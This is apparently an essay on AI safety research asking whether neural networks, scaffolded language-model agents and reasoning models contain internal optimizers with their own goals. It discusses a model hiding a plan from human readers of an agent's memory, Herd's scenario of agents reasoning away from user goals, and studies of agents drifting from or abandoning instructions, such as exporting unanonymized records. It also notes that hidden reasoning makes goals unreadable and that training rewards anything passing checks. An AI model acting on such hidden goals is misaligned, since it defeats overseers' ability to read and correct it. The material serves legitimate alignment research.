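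These results show that trained networks can do more than match patterns. Reinforcement learning produced a search inside the Sokoban network even though nobody programmed one. That supports Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that training may produce a search inside a network when nothing around it provides one. It doesn't justify the bridging premise, because the Sokoban network had to plan by itself, unlike the component in the notebook loop. Sokoban and chess are also unusually well suited to this kind of search, with a fully visible board, a small set of possible moves and the same objective in every game.

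*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes a small, much simpler network that learned to find paths through trees, which are branching diagrams with a single starting point. The network receives a shuffled list of the tree's links and a destination that varies between problems, then works backwards from the destination to find the path. When the path is too long for its number of layers, it also works backwards from other points at the same time. It found the correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not encountered in training.

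This is backchaining inside a network, but it involves little choice. Each point in such a tree has only one predecessor, so the network can trace the path back from the destination without needing an objective to choose between routes. The destination comes from the input, as the goal does in the notebook loop.

In the tree and Sokoban networks, the activations represent the parts of the goal that vary between puzzles, such as the destination or the positions of the targets. The parts that never vary, such as the rule that boxes belong on targets, seem to be built into how the network processes everything else. A plausible reason is that the network has to represent a goal that changes between puzzles, but training can build a constant goal directly into the procedure. Two kinds of network are too few to establish a general rule.

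If the pattern holds more widely, dangerous goals are harder to detect. An unintended goal that stays the same for every input might never be represented separately in a way that a probe could find, even if the network reliably pursued it.

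## Language-model agents whose goal and plan are kept by surrounding software

A language-model agent works on whatever task a user types in, whereas the chess and Sokoban networks have the same objective in every game. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which stores the text of the task until the work ends. It resembles the notebook loop more closely than any other real system does, but its network does much more than the notebook component did.

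### One cycle of the loop

Many of these agents follow a pattern from ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a scheme in which the model alternates between writing a thought and naming an action. AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, ran a similar loop and had the model divide its goal into smaller tasks. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard cycle. Applied to the village pump, it goes like this:

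1. A council member types "get the pump running by Friday", and the scaffold saves the sentence.
2. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the goal, a description of each available tool (a parts catalogue, email, an account with a spending limit) and the record of what has happened so far.
3. The model writes a thought, such as "the mechanic reported a worn seal, so I need a new one", and then an action in a fixed format: search the catalogue for a seal.
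4. The scaffold checks the action against its list of permissions and runs the search.
5. The scaffold adds the result, "out of stock until Monday", to the record.
6. If the model has declared the job finished, or the loop has reached its limit on cycles, the scaffold stops. Otherwise it assembles a new prompt with the longer record, and the model has to find a way round the missing seal.

The weights never change, so if someone deleted the scaffold's files after the fifth step, no information about this pump, the seal or Friday would remain.

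*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls the boundary between the model and the surrounding software a Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division of mind from body. Permissions, the memory format, and the rules for retrying and stopping are on the software's side, and the model can take them into account only if the software writes them into the prompt. In the paper's terms, control is exogenous when people or software outside the model set the goal, check the results and decide when to stop, and endogenous when the model has learned to do these things itself. Most current agents mix the two.

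The boundary between the model and the surrounding software doesn't depend on how the model is trained. Developers can train the model to predict text, to earn rewards, or both, without changing that software. As with the notebook component, a diagram of the finished agent can't show what training selected.

### Four parts of an agent

Anything that acts effectively seems to need goals, awareness of its situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to carry plans out. These usually come together in a human being, but people can also divide them up. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient supplies everything except the goal, which comes from what the patient would have wanted. In a language-model agent, the division looks like this:

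| Part | Outside the network | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The saved text of the task | A way of interpreting the text, and any tendencies from training |
| Situational awareness | The record of actions and results | General knowledge of pumps, shops and mechanics |
| Planning capacity | Written plans, and rules for retrying and stopping | The choice of each next step |
| Implementation capacity | Tools, accounts and permissions | The ability to write commands that the scaffold accepts |

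Every row has something in both columns, so people on either side of the argument can use the same agent as their example. They also disagree about vocabulary. One commenter disliked the phrase "scaffolded language model" because people don't call a program that relies on an operating system a "scaffolded system call". On that view, the agent is the program, and the language model is a service the program uses.

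### A goal that people can read and edit

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent's beliefs and desires are sentences in its memory. For example, an agent might look for a seal because its memory file contains a sentence about repairing a pump. If the sentence were about repairing a roof, the agent would look for tiles instead. If they are right, people can find out what an agent wants by reading its memory file, and change what it wants by editing the file.

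One worry is that the model has desires of its own and uses the agent to serve them. The argument against this was that the model would first have to work out, from an ordinary-looking prompt such as a request to rate sentences for importance, that its answer would steer an agent. It would then have to devise a plan to exploit this, and store the plan where it could retrieve it on the next call but no human reader would notice it. Because the weights stay fixed while the agent runs, the model could store the plan only in the memory file, which people can read.

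A critic thought the first requirement was easy to meet, because a capable model could infer from its prompt that it was inside a loop. An agent's prompt is long and full of text that resembles the model's own writing, and it may list the first few ideas the model would have produced, with the reasons they failed. The critic had a stronger answer to the storage problem. A model that arrives at a plan from one prompt can arrive at it again from the next, so it need not store the plan. If the weights favour a particular supplier, they will favour the same supplier on every call. The single-network machine also kept its goal in its weights and worked out its plan afresh on each pass.

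The critic is right that a readable file doesn't rule out a hidden goal in the model, though this isn't evidence that any model has one. The original defence is also strongest for models not trained as agents, but developers now train models on whole task runs.

### A slot for a goal, or a goal without a body

Whether or not it has hidden desires, an agent still has to interpret its written goal. "Get the pump running by Friday" doesn't specify whether the agent may take a seal from the school's pump. The council can add a sentence about the school, but it can't cover every case, and the network's weights determine how the agent interprets the goal in the remaining cases.

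Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, once hoped that this remainder could stay small because a scaffold would keep prompting a largely goal-free model with its task, and the prompts would outweigh any slight tendencies the model had. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), he explains why he gave up most of that hope. Customers want agents that finish long jobs, so developers train models to pursue goals persistently. He argues that training on many different tasks produces something like a "goal slot" but doesn't guarantee that people will choose the goal that fills it.

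Herd argues that an agent that has finished sorting product reviews needs to recall why it was sorting them so that it can return to the larger task. Only a label separates the user's goal from the steps beneath it, so a model that keeps working out the purpose of each step may eventually do the same for the user's goal. It might conclude that its purpose is to follow instructions, or that a sentence which a script keeps inserting into its prompt was never its own goal. Herd doubts that training would reliably prevent this. Training penalizes a change of goal only when one occurs, so it exerts less pressure once such changes have become rare, and stronger pressure to change goals after release might overcome what the model had learned.

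Herd presents this as a scenario, and as of September 2025 he knew of no experiment that had tested it directly. But it describes how a written goal might stop guiding an agent without anyone editing the file.

*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (Mateusz Bagiński, 2026) borrows the term "scaffolded reproducer" from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who uses it for things such as viruses that reproduce only with machinery belonging to something else. By analogy, a scaffolded agent achieves its goals only through "agentic machinery" that is not its own. Such an agent is a goal that needs outside machinery, the reverse of a model with a goal slot, which is machinery that needs a goal. On this view, the sentence about the pump would be the scaffolded agent, and the language model would correspond to the cell that a virus infects.

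It is odd to call a sentence an agent, and Bagiński offers "scaffolded optimizer" as a name that implies less. The comparison is still useful because it suggests two experiments, which are to put a different sentence into the same system and to remove the sentence.

### Changing the goal partway through

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its stated goal as it works. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input, set the goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. The agents then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal but no instruction to adopt it. The drift score ranged from 0, when an agent's investments followed its goal as closely as they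 did without this pressure, to 1.

All four models drifted when the system prompt only stated the goal. Scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift in every case. Messages that appealed to helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, which developers train into these models, worked better than blunt demands.

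In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then switch back at the right time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although under the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after only 16 steps.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the whole profit-seeking phase with a single token (a word or part of a word) repeated to the same total length. Most of the drift disappeared, which suggests that distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. In another test they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more random strings the record contained, the more the weaker agents later failed at their task. Arike and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence that agents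 continue whatever pattern is in their record, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

If they are right, a scaffold stores the goal twice, once in words at the top of the prompt and once by example in the record of past actions, and the two can conflict. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund simulation with newer models, all of which held to their goal for 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then had these models take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Several continued to drift, and in the hardest version of the experiment only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. The others often bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where the task was to put patients in order, so the effect depends on the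 setting.

The same study contains something close to Christiano's retargeting test. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The experimenters then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change, and ran the agent for 10 more steps. Models from the GPT and Gemini families switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, though the version of Sonnet that reasons in writing before it acts usually switched.

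Standard Sonnet's failure to switch is more likely due to the 15 steps of its own profit-seeking that remained in the record, along with the emails and articles that now argued for profit, than to a fixed desire for profit of the kind the retargeting test is meant to detect. When Menon and colleagues asked for profit in the system prompt and then immediately asked for low emissions in a user message, the same model consistently chose low emissions. In the test where it failed to switch, the experimenters had changed the stated goal but left the rest of the record alone. A cleaner retargeting test would clear or rewrite the rest of the record too.

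### Instructions that oppose trained values

Networks do have tendencies of their own, and the clearest measurements come from programming. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve requests in random order and an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, the code contained comments favouring the opposite. The researchers also reversed both the instruction and the comments to see whether the agents departed from the instruction equally in each direction.

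The agents did not follow all their instructions equally well. When GPT-5 mini was told to favour speed but the comments favoured security, it was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth request. It followed instructions to favour security far more faithfully. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both abandoned an instruction to keep personal data unmasked when the comments favoured privacy, but they almost never abandoned an instruction to protect privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 did abandon one, and told the user that it was exporting records without anonymizing them.

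The comments had to differ between the two directions, so their wording may explain some of the asymmetry. But wording can't explain why models that read the same comments moved in opposite directions. Those models also had the same scaffold and stated goal, so the difference must come from their networks.

This tendency falls well short of a rival goal. Saebo and colleagues' agents did the programming they had been asked to do, and chose one setting over another while doing it. Saebo and colleagues don't report agents looking for data to protect, or working round obstacles to protect it. In Gillen and Barnett's terms, this looks more like a constraint on actions than an outcome goal. Still, the tendency means that people can't fully control the agent by editing the task file. It also gives outsiders some control, because anyone who can add a comment to the code can try to steer the model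 away from its instructions by appealing to its values.

### Taking the task away

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models in a ReAct loop with a memory and told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle it wrote itself a note for the next.

GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, gave themselves projects in every run. In one run, o3 started with how ants find routes, invented a variant in which some trails repel other ants, and wrote code for it. It could not run the code, but found four bugs by reasoning through it step by step. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three of its runs on questions about its own nature. The other three models' behavior varied between runs.

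An agent given no goal therefore adopts one, and which goal it adopts depends partly on the network. However, Szeider's prompt gave the model some direction by describing it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and telling it to choose what to explore, and three runs per model is a small sample. The scaffold also helped the projects last. Early in its run, o3's network chose and wrote down the aim of building up a body of knowledge, and the scaffold preserved that aim by starting each later cycle with o3's earlier notes.

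In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), the agent normally writes its own task, and a standard ReAct loop carries it out. The goal is stored outside the network in plain words, where people can read and delete it, even though no person chose it. Finding a goal in a file therefore doesn't show where the goal came from.

### One model with two memories

The experiments so far changed only the goal, but a test from September 2026 kept the goal and changed the surrounding software. It used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover how each game works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how OpenAI's flagship model did with two different harnesses (the software that testers put around a model).

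Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features OpenAI designed for the model. This second harness retains the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long.

Those are the best scores from each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the plain memory and 98.6% with the good memory. At the lowest setting, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra therefore did 34 points better with the good memory and the least reasoning than with the plain memory and the most. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI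 model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

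The weights were the same under both harnesses, and neither harness contained any knowledge of the games. Astra's network worked out the rules, and the harness determined how much of that work was still available several moves later. The 99.9% score depended on both, so it can't be divided into a share for the network and a share for the harness. ARC Prize reports both scores because one compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures how well a model performs with the memory its makers built for it.

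This is a problem for the view that an agent's planning shows an optimizer inside its network. If success at long problems measured how much of an optimizer a network contains, the same weights would contain more of one under the Provider Adapter than under the Standard harness.

However, the comparison doesn't show where the goal was kept, because Astra was trying to win the games in both cases and only its memory differed. The definition of winning could have been in its notes or its retained reasoning, and its tendency to pursue a win could have come from the prompt or from training. Finding out would require a test that kept the memory fixed and changed the goal, for instance by asking Astra to lose.

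The better memory also makes an agent's goals harder to read. People can inspect the notes that the Standard harness keeps. For example, one of Astra's notes contained a plan to extend one mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first. But the reasoning that the Provider Adapter retains is hidden even from ARC Prize. A goal can therefore be outside the weights and still be unreadable, which the argument from readable memory doesn't account for.

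In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own code. For one maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Ordinary software then searched for routes, as it searches for moves in AlphaGo Zero, but Astra's network had written this software during the game.

### General planning with a supplied objective

Together, these results fit a narrower claim than the network reading makes, namely that a network may contain a general ability to plan while the objective comes from outside. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of this inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, steer through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a goal square marked in the prompt. Its behaviour followed the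 goal it was given, and swapping the start and the goal, or rotating or reflecting the grid, made no significant difference to how well it did.

Probes of the model's activations recovered a rough map showing the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and also recovered several upcoming moves. The network had evidently taken the goal from the text and represented it internally while it worked. The usual doubts about probes apply, especially because the map probes were non-linear, but the model's moves broadly agreed with the decoded maps.

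The agent sometimes pursued an object that didn't help it reach its stated goal. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues had explained in the prompt what keys were for, and keys are usually worth having in games, so a habit of collecting keys would explain these results just as well as a desire for them.

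| Question | Language model alone | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the system store the goal? | In the activations, while it processes the prompt; the weights hold tendencies that affect how it pursues the goal | In the text of the task, and by example in the record |
| Where does the search run? | In the choice of each step, as far as that choice involves a search | Over many cycles of attempts and results, and sometimes in code that the model writes |
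| What persists between steps? | Only the weights | The task, the record, and any notes or retained reasoning |
| What did training select? | Weights that predict text, and then weights that complete many different tasks | The same weights; developers write most of the software themselves |

Whether such a network is an internal optimizer depends first on whether it searches. If it compares possible steps within a pass and scores them against the goal it has just read, it meets the 2019 definition, because the objective is represented inside it at that moment. If it proposes a likely next step from experience, and the agent compares steps over later cycles as attempts fail, the network doesn't meet the definition and only the whole agent is an optimizer. Neither the drift studies nor the ARC-AGI-3 scores can distinguish these cases.

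Even if the network does search, it would be an internal optimizer only for the current user's objective, which the next user would replace. It need not have the lasting objective, formed in training, that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

A defender of the network reading could answer that the network does have a lasting objective, which is to do whatever the prompt asks. A network with that objective would pass the retargeting test, so testing for it requires conflicting instructions. Menon and colleagues' results on such conflicts are mixed. The two GPT-5 models they tested always put the system prompt above the user's message. The Gemini models reliably changed course when the experimenters edited the system prompt, but did not follow the same kind of prompt when a user contradicted it. A single fixed objective of obeying the system prompt would not produce both Gemini results. Several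 learned rules for picking up goals from text might, and so might an objective that ranks the latest request highest, but nobody has yet run the experiments that would distinguish these two explanations.

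## Reasoning models: a plan written out by the network that reads it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. It needs only enough surrounding software to feed each new token back in as input. In the notebook loop, a program chose the next question and decided when the plan was finished. A reasoning model does both in text that it writes and then rereads. The relevant distinction here is therefore between one pass through the weights and the text that the same weights produce over many passes.

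### Why long reasoning may have to go through text

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of their input in parallel, one layer at a time. At each position in the text, a layer can use what the layer below computed there and at earlier positions. Within a single pass through the network, a lower layer can't use the results of a higher one. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can carry out in one pass. Writing a token lets the model continue the calculation beyond this limit, because it reads that token at the bottom layer on the next pass.

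Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the second. Someone swaps cups 2 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 2. A reasoning model can write down the ball's position after each swap, in this case 4, 1, 1 and 2. To work out each position, it needs only the previous position and the next swap, so the work per pass hardly changes whether there are four swaps or 4,000.

A model that has to answer immediately must process the whole list of swaps within its layers. It can save time by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. That takes two rounds for four swaps and 12 for 4,000. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the model can carry out.

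Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different amounts of writing make possible. The cup game is an example of a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them as it reads its input. They prove that a transformer can run any such machine by the method above, writing one state per token. Their main results, for an input of length n, are these:

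| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of a fixed depth can solve; this excludes some finite-state machines |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, but still not whether a route exists through a map of one-way links |
| About n | Every finite-state machine |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

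Finding out whether a route exists is the simplest form of planning, since a plan is a route from the present situation to the desired one. A transformer can do this for maps of any size if it writes a number of tokens proportional to n², and it may need fewer.

The negative results depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures, such as that circuits of fixed depth can't run every finite-state machine. They also assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows only logarithmically with the text's length. The positive results are for an idealized transformer, which divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects and has a slightly more flexible normalization step than usual. They show that suitable weights exist, but as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, they don't show that training will produce them. Because these results concern inputs of unlimited length, they also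 don't show how many steps a particular model can perform in one pass.

### The depth of a single pass

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate an upper limit on the opaque serial depth of real models. This is the length of the longest unreadable sequence of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, in which each operation has to wait for the one before. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. The count starts again whenever the computation goes through something people can read, such as a written token.

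For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limit is 4,490 steps per pass in the version with one billion weights and 11,662 in the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many weights but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text it reads adds just 20 steps. But to write 10,000 tokens, it runs 10,000 passes in sequence, which allows about 117 million steps.

These are steps of arithmetic, and a step of reasoning uses many of them. In a 28-layer model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues also measured, each layer accounts for about 146 arithmetic steps. They note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of low depth can't solve the general problem of planning when actions have uncertain results. They take this to suggest that a network of limited depth could do little planning in a single pass, although a hard general problem has many easy cases.

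Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that depth has risen slowly across models with published weights and closely tracks the number of layers. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist, replying to concerns about Astra's design, said the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra's advantage over GPT-4 on long problems doesn't come from a much longer sequence of hidden steps.

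The limit belongs to the standard transformer, and other designs escape it:

- **Recurrent layers** carry activations from one token to the next, so hidden depth grows with the length of the text.
- **Continuous chains of thought** feed the network's final activations back in place of a written token, so every "thought" adds the depth of another full pass.
- **Memory that stores activations** between requests removes any limit based on the size of the network or the length of the text.
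- **Text diffusion models** write a rough version of a whole passage and revise it repeatedly, so the answer depends on whether people can read the drafts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts one such model's depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if they can't, and 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield and colleagues count ordinary written tokens as readable even when further training has made the text hard to follow. Their measure is useful for comparing designs before training, but a low value does not guarantee that a person could follow the plan.

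### Problems solved without writing

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the limit directly in *Ceiling of a Task*. They trained small transformers on a harder version of the cup game, with 60 possible arrangements, to give the arrangement after each move without writing anything in between. Two-layer networks stayed correct for about 8 moves, four-layer networks for about 30 and eight-layer networks for about 110. Each doubling of the layers gave a little less than four times as many moves.

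Networks trained to write down every arrangement solved lists of up to 128 moves without a mistake. When the researchers replaced the writing with filler, accuracy fell to chance level, about one in 60, even on lists of eight moves, which a four-layer network can learn to handle in one pass. Erasing a model's text therefore tests what the model has learned to do without it, which may be less than a network with that many layers could learn to do.

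The same caution applies to larger models. He and colleagues described the problem in words to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. With written reasoning, it found the right arrangement 62% of the time after four moves and 29% after eight. Without it, none of the Qwen3 models scored above 3% at any length. They did equally badly on two easier versions that a single pass through the network could in principle solve, so a shortage of layers can't explain those failures.

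On school and competition mathematics, how much a model needs text depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. Erasing the reasoning lowered four open models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. With an empty chain, Qwen3-32B solved nothing on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, a drop of 82 points. The largest model did best on MATH-500 without text, but it was no less dependent on text for the remaining problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found similarly that, with no reasoning steps, a model solved about 20% of easy word problems in languages such as French and Chinese, but this ability largely disappeared on translated AIME problems. Models that have learned to write first would probably do better on such tests if they had practice at answering immediately.

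Some dependent steps take place inside a pass. Anthropic traced one case in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and its activations represented Texas along the way. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". But two steps can be difficult for a smaller model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that when models with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, had to follow one link in a text and then recall a birth year, they were right only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

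### A rhyme chosen before its line

Lindsey and colleagues also found a small plan. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to write the line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

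To trace this, the researchers built a more readable copy of part of the network using 30 million features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They used the copy to map how features affected one another, then tested the map by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a line ending in "habit", and adding the "green" feature made it write one ending in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" produced the chosen ending 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the change worked only when the researchers made it at the line break.

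The planned word also affected the words before it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which set up a comparison with a rabbit. This is backchaining on a small scale, because the model represents the last word as an outcome and chooses earlier words that will lead to it. The plan was in activations at the line break, where later passes could use it, and the word "rabbit" had not yet been written anywhere.

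The plan covers only one line, and the evidence has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some plans or because the model didn't always make one. Their maps gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't claim to measure how common they are. They also didn't show that the model scored "rabbit" and "habit" against a separate objective. The two words may have competed on how well they fitted the rhyme and the subject, much as routes compete in the Sokoban network.

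Several groups have looked for the same thing in other models. *What's the plan?* applies simpler methods to many of them and finds that steering can change a coming rhyme or the answer to a question. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But patching the activations there showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them.

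*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard. A representation counts as a plan only if it helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" instead of "a". Some models passed this test in simple sentences, and removing the feature for "accountant" changed their output. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering models towards a particular word led to more planning, especially in larger models, so they may have some planning ability that they rarely use.

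A network that can aim for the end of a line does more than the notebook component, which used only the previous step. That is still much less than holding a plan for a month's work in its activations. If a standard language model carries out such a plan, it probably has to write most of the plan out as text and read it back.

### Whether writing one step at a time is planning

Some researchers doubt that the text contains planning either. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning is greedy: the model picks whatever looks best locally at each step and can't revise an early choice because of its distant consequences. If they are right, a model could write thousands of sensible-looking steps without the whole system working back from an outcome.

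Wang and colleagues model reasoning as a rule that gives each available action a score û and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the village council scores patching the old seal at 0.8 and ordering a new one at 0.6. It chooses the patch, which damages the pump beyond repair. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any rule that scores one action above another, someone can construct a situation like this with as large a loss as they like. Beam search, which keeps the few most promising partial plans instead of one, can fail in the same way by discarding the right plan at the first step. In some of these situations, looking one step ahead before choosing gives the best possible result.

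Their main experiments use questions that a model answers by following links in a database of facts, where a correct route always exists. They kept the language model and the scaffold the same and changed only how the next link was chosen. They also compared these methods with FLARE, their own system, which uses a tree search to try out possible futures, passes their values back to the first step, and plans again after every move. They deliberately included attractive first steps that led nowhere useful.

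| Method | Took the misleading first step | Recovered after a first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short look-ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

All the methods performed equally well when forced to take the correct first step, so most of the poor performance came from choosing the wrong first step. With FLARE, a model with eight billion weights often beat the much larger GPT-4o when GPT-4o chose one step at a time.

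This is good evidence that looking ahead helps, but weaker evidence that reasoning models don't look ahead. The proofs allow the score to ignore the future. If the score correctly estimated the final result, picking the highest score at every step would be the best possible policy. AlphaGo Zero's network plays strong Go by picking one move at a time, because training has built the results of many searches into its preferences. The proofs also depend on choosing the situation after the scoring rule is fixed, and the same method can defeat a look-ahead of any fixed length by placing a trap just beyond it.

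Writing a sentence doesn't commit a model to an action. Before it calls the mechanic, a model can write that a patch might damage the pump, reject that option and consider ordering a seal, which would be look-ahead in text. The database experiments used versions of Llama and GPT-4o, which were not trained to reason at length in this way.

Wang and colleagues' results in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, also count against their broader claim. An ordinary ReAct agent succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and one with FLARE in 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning that wrote out its thoughts reached 77.4% without an outside search, so training provided almost all the benefit of an outside search here. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as doing the planning beforehand and embedding it in the weights, and they credit this agent with partial look-ahead.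 Results from one simulated environment can't settle the matter.

### What training on outcomes selects

Developers now train reasoning models largely on outcomes. The model attempts a task from start to finish, perhaps writing thousands of tokens and using tools along the way. A checker then gives one reward for the whole run, for instance according to whether a program passes its tests. In a simplified form of a common method, the change to the weights θ is proportional to

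Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) · Σₜ ∇ log p(tokenᵢₜ | all text before it)

Here Rᵢ is the reward for run i, R̄ is the average reward over several runs on the same task, and the second sum covers every token the model wrote in run i. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction to adjust the weights to make each token more likely.

Suppose a model tries eight times to get a simulated pump running and succeeds twice. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes every token in the two successful runs more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and every token in the six failures less likely, with a strength of 0.25. A useful remark near the start of a run gets credit for a result 10,000 tokens later. A useless remark in the same run also gets credit, but the effects of useless remarks tend to cancel out over many runs.

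Sheffield and colleagues emphasize that the training signal never passes back through a written token into the pass that produced it. When a run succeeds, the signal can make its tokens more likely, but it can't finely adjust the activations behind a token to suit a later pass. The search for better weights therefore mostly explores variations on text the model was already likely to write.

Even so, this is close to the change the imaginary developers made when they stopped grading the notebook component on single answers and started rewarding it for running pumps. This kind of training selects weights that reach the result over a whole run with text and tools. If checking a plan, dropping it and trying another route earns more reward, those habits become more common. So does anything else that passes the checker, whether or not the developers wanted it.

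| Question | One pass | Model with the text it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the system store the goal? | In activations computed from the prompt, and possibly in the weights | In the prompt, and in any restatement the model writes |
| Where does the search run? | In the layers, for short plans such as the end of a line | In the text, when the model writes out options and rejects some |
| What persists between steps? | The weights | The weights and the text, along with activations that the model can compute again from the text |
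| What did training select? | Weights that predict text, then weights that contribute to successful runs | The same weights; no programmer writes the search |

### Does this make the network an internal optimizer?

The strongest reason to say yes is that a reasoning model resembles the Sokoban network. Outside software carried that network's half-finished plan from one pass to the next, but it was still reasonable to locate the search in the network, because its weights held the rules for finding a route. The software around a reasoning model does little more, copying out each token and feeding it back. The rules for proposing a step, noticing a mistake and trying something else are again in the weights, and training put them there. It would be odd to stop counting the search as internal just because its notes are in English instead of numbers.

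This argument is a good reason not to treat a reasoning model as another notebook loop. In a reasoning model, the network itself does the job that the program does in the loop. Reasoning models are also more like the agents that worried Hubinger and colleagues, because training selects weights that reach results in varied conditions.

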